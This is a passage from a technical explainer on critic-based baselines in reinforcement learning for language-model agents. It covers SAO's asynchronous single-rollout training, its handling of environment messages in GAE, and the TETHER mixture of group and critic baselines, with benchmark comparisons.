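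Critics are now coming back, mainly for agents that write code or use tools over many turns. *SPO++* (2026) lists several recent methods that learn from a single response per prompt using a learned value. Not all of them assign credit to individual tokens. V0, for example, predicts the chance of success only at the start, so it replaces the group average but doesn't distinguish between tokens.

The main practical motive for using a critic is speed. A group average can't be computed until the slowest response finishes, which for an agent can take far longer than the others, and by then the model that produced the early responses is out of date. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAO, which avoids this wait by training on each response as soon as it arrives and using a critic as the baseline. SAO is used in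 training GLM-5.2, an open production model with 750 billion parameters.

SAO pretrains the critic on a large set of responses, updates it twice for every policy update, and freezes its attention layers because they had made training unstable. Like VAPO, it adjusts λ to the length of the response, but it uses 1.5 instead of 0.05 as the constant in the formula. The final reward then keeps about half its weight even at the first token, so the advantages depend much less on the critic.

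In experiments with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Hou and colleagues compared SAO with a version of GRPO that handled outdated data the same way.

| Benchmark | GRPO | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | 27.0 | 29.8 |

The columns differ in the range of prompts per update as well as in the critic. In the maths runs, a batch of 128 responses covered 128 prompts with SAO and 16 with GRPO. A better test of the critic is another run that used one response at a time but replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt. That run did reasonably well but fell far short of SAO.

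SAO also changes GAE for agents that receive messages from their environment, such as the output of a program. It skips the message's tokens and compares the critic's prediction at the end of one action with its prediction at the start of the next. Hou and colleagues describe this as filtering out the randomness of the feedback. It avoids predictions in the middle of a message, but the next prediction still depends on the whole message. If a search happens to return a useful page, the rise in predicted value is credited to the action before it, as luck was in the hockey example.

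Developers who already use groups can also combine both baselines. Besides giving critics privileged information, Venkatraman and colleagues propose a mixture called TETHER:

b = (1 − ρ) × (average reward of the other responses) + ρ × (critic's prediction)

The weight ρ starts at zero and then follows the mixture that best predicted the rewards in earlier batches. It never uses the current batch, because the baseline would then depend on the responses it is used to evaluate. In tests on four kinds of tasks with 4-billion-parameter models, TETHER always did better than the critic alone. It beat the group average on reasoning puzzles and formal proofs, matched it on predicting what programs do, and did worse on Sudoku.

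On Sudoku, ρ rose higher than on any other task, although training with the critic alone had gone worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic eventually became accurate, but that relying on it too early had already harmed the policy. If so, a critic's accuracy at the end of training is weak evidence of how good the advantages were while the policy was learning from them.
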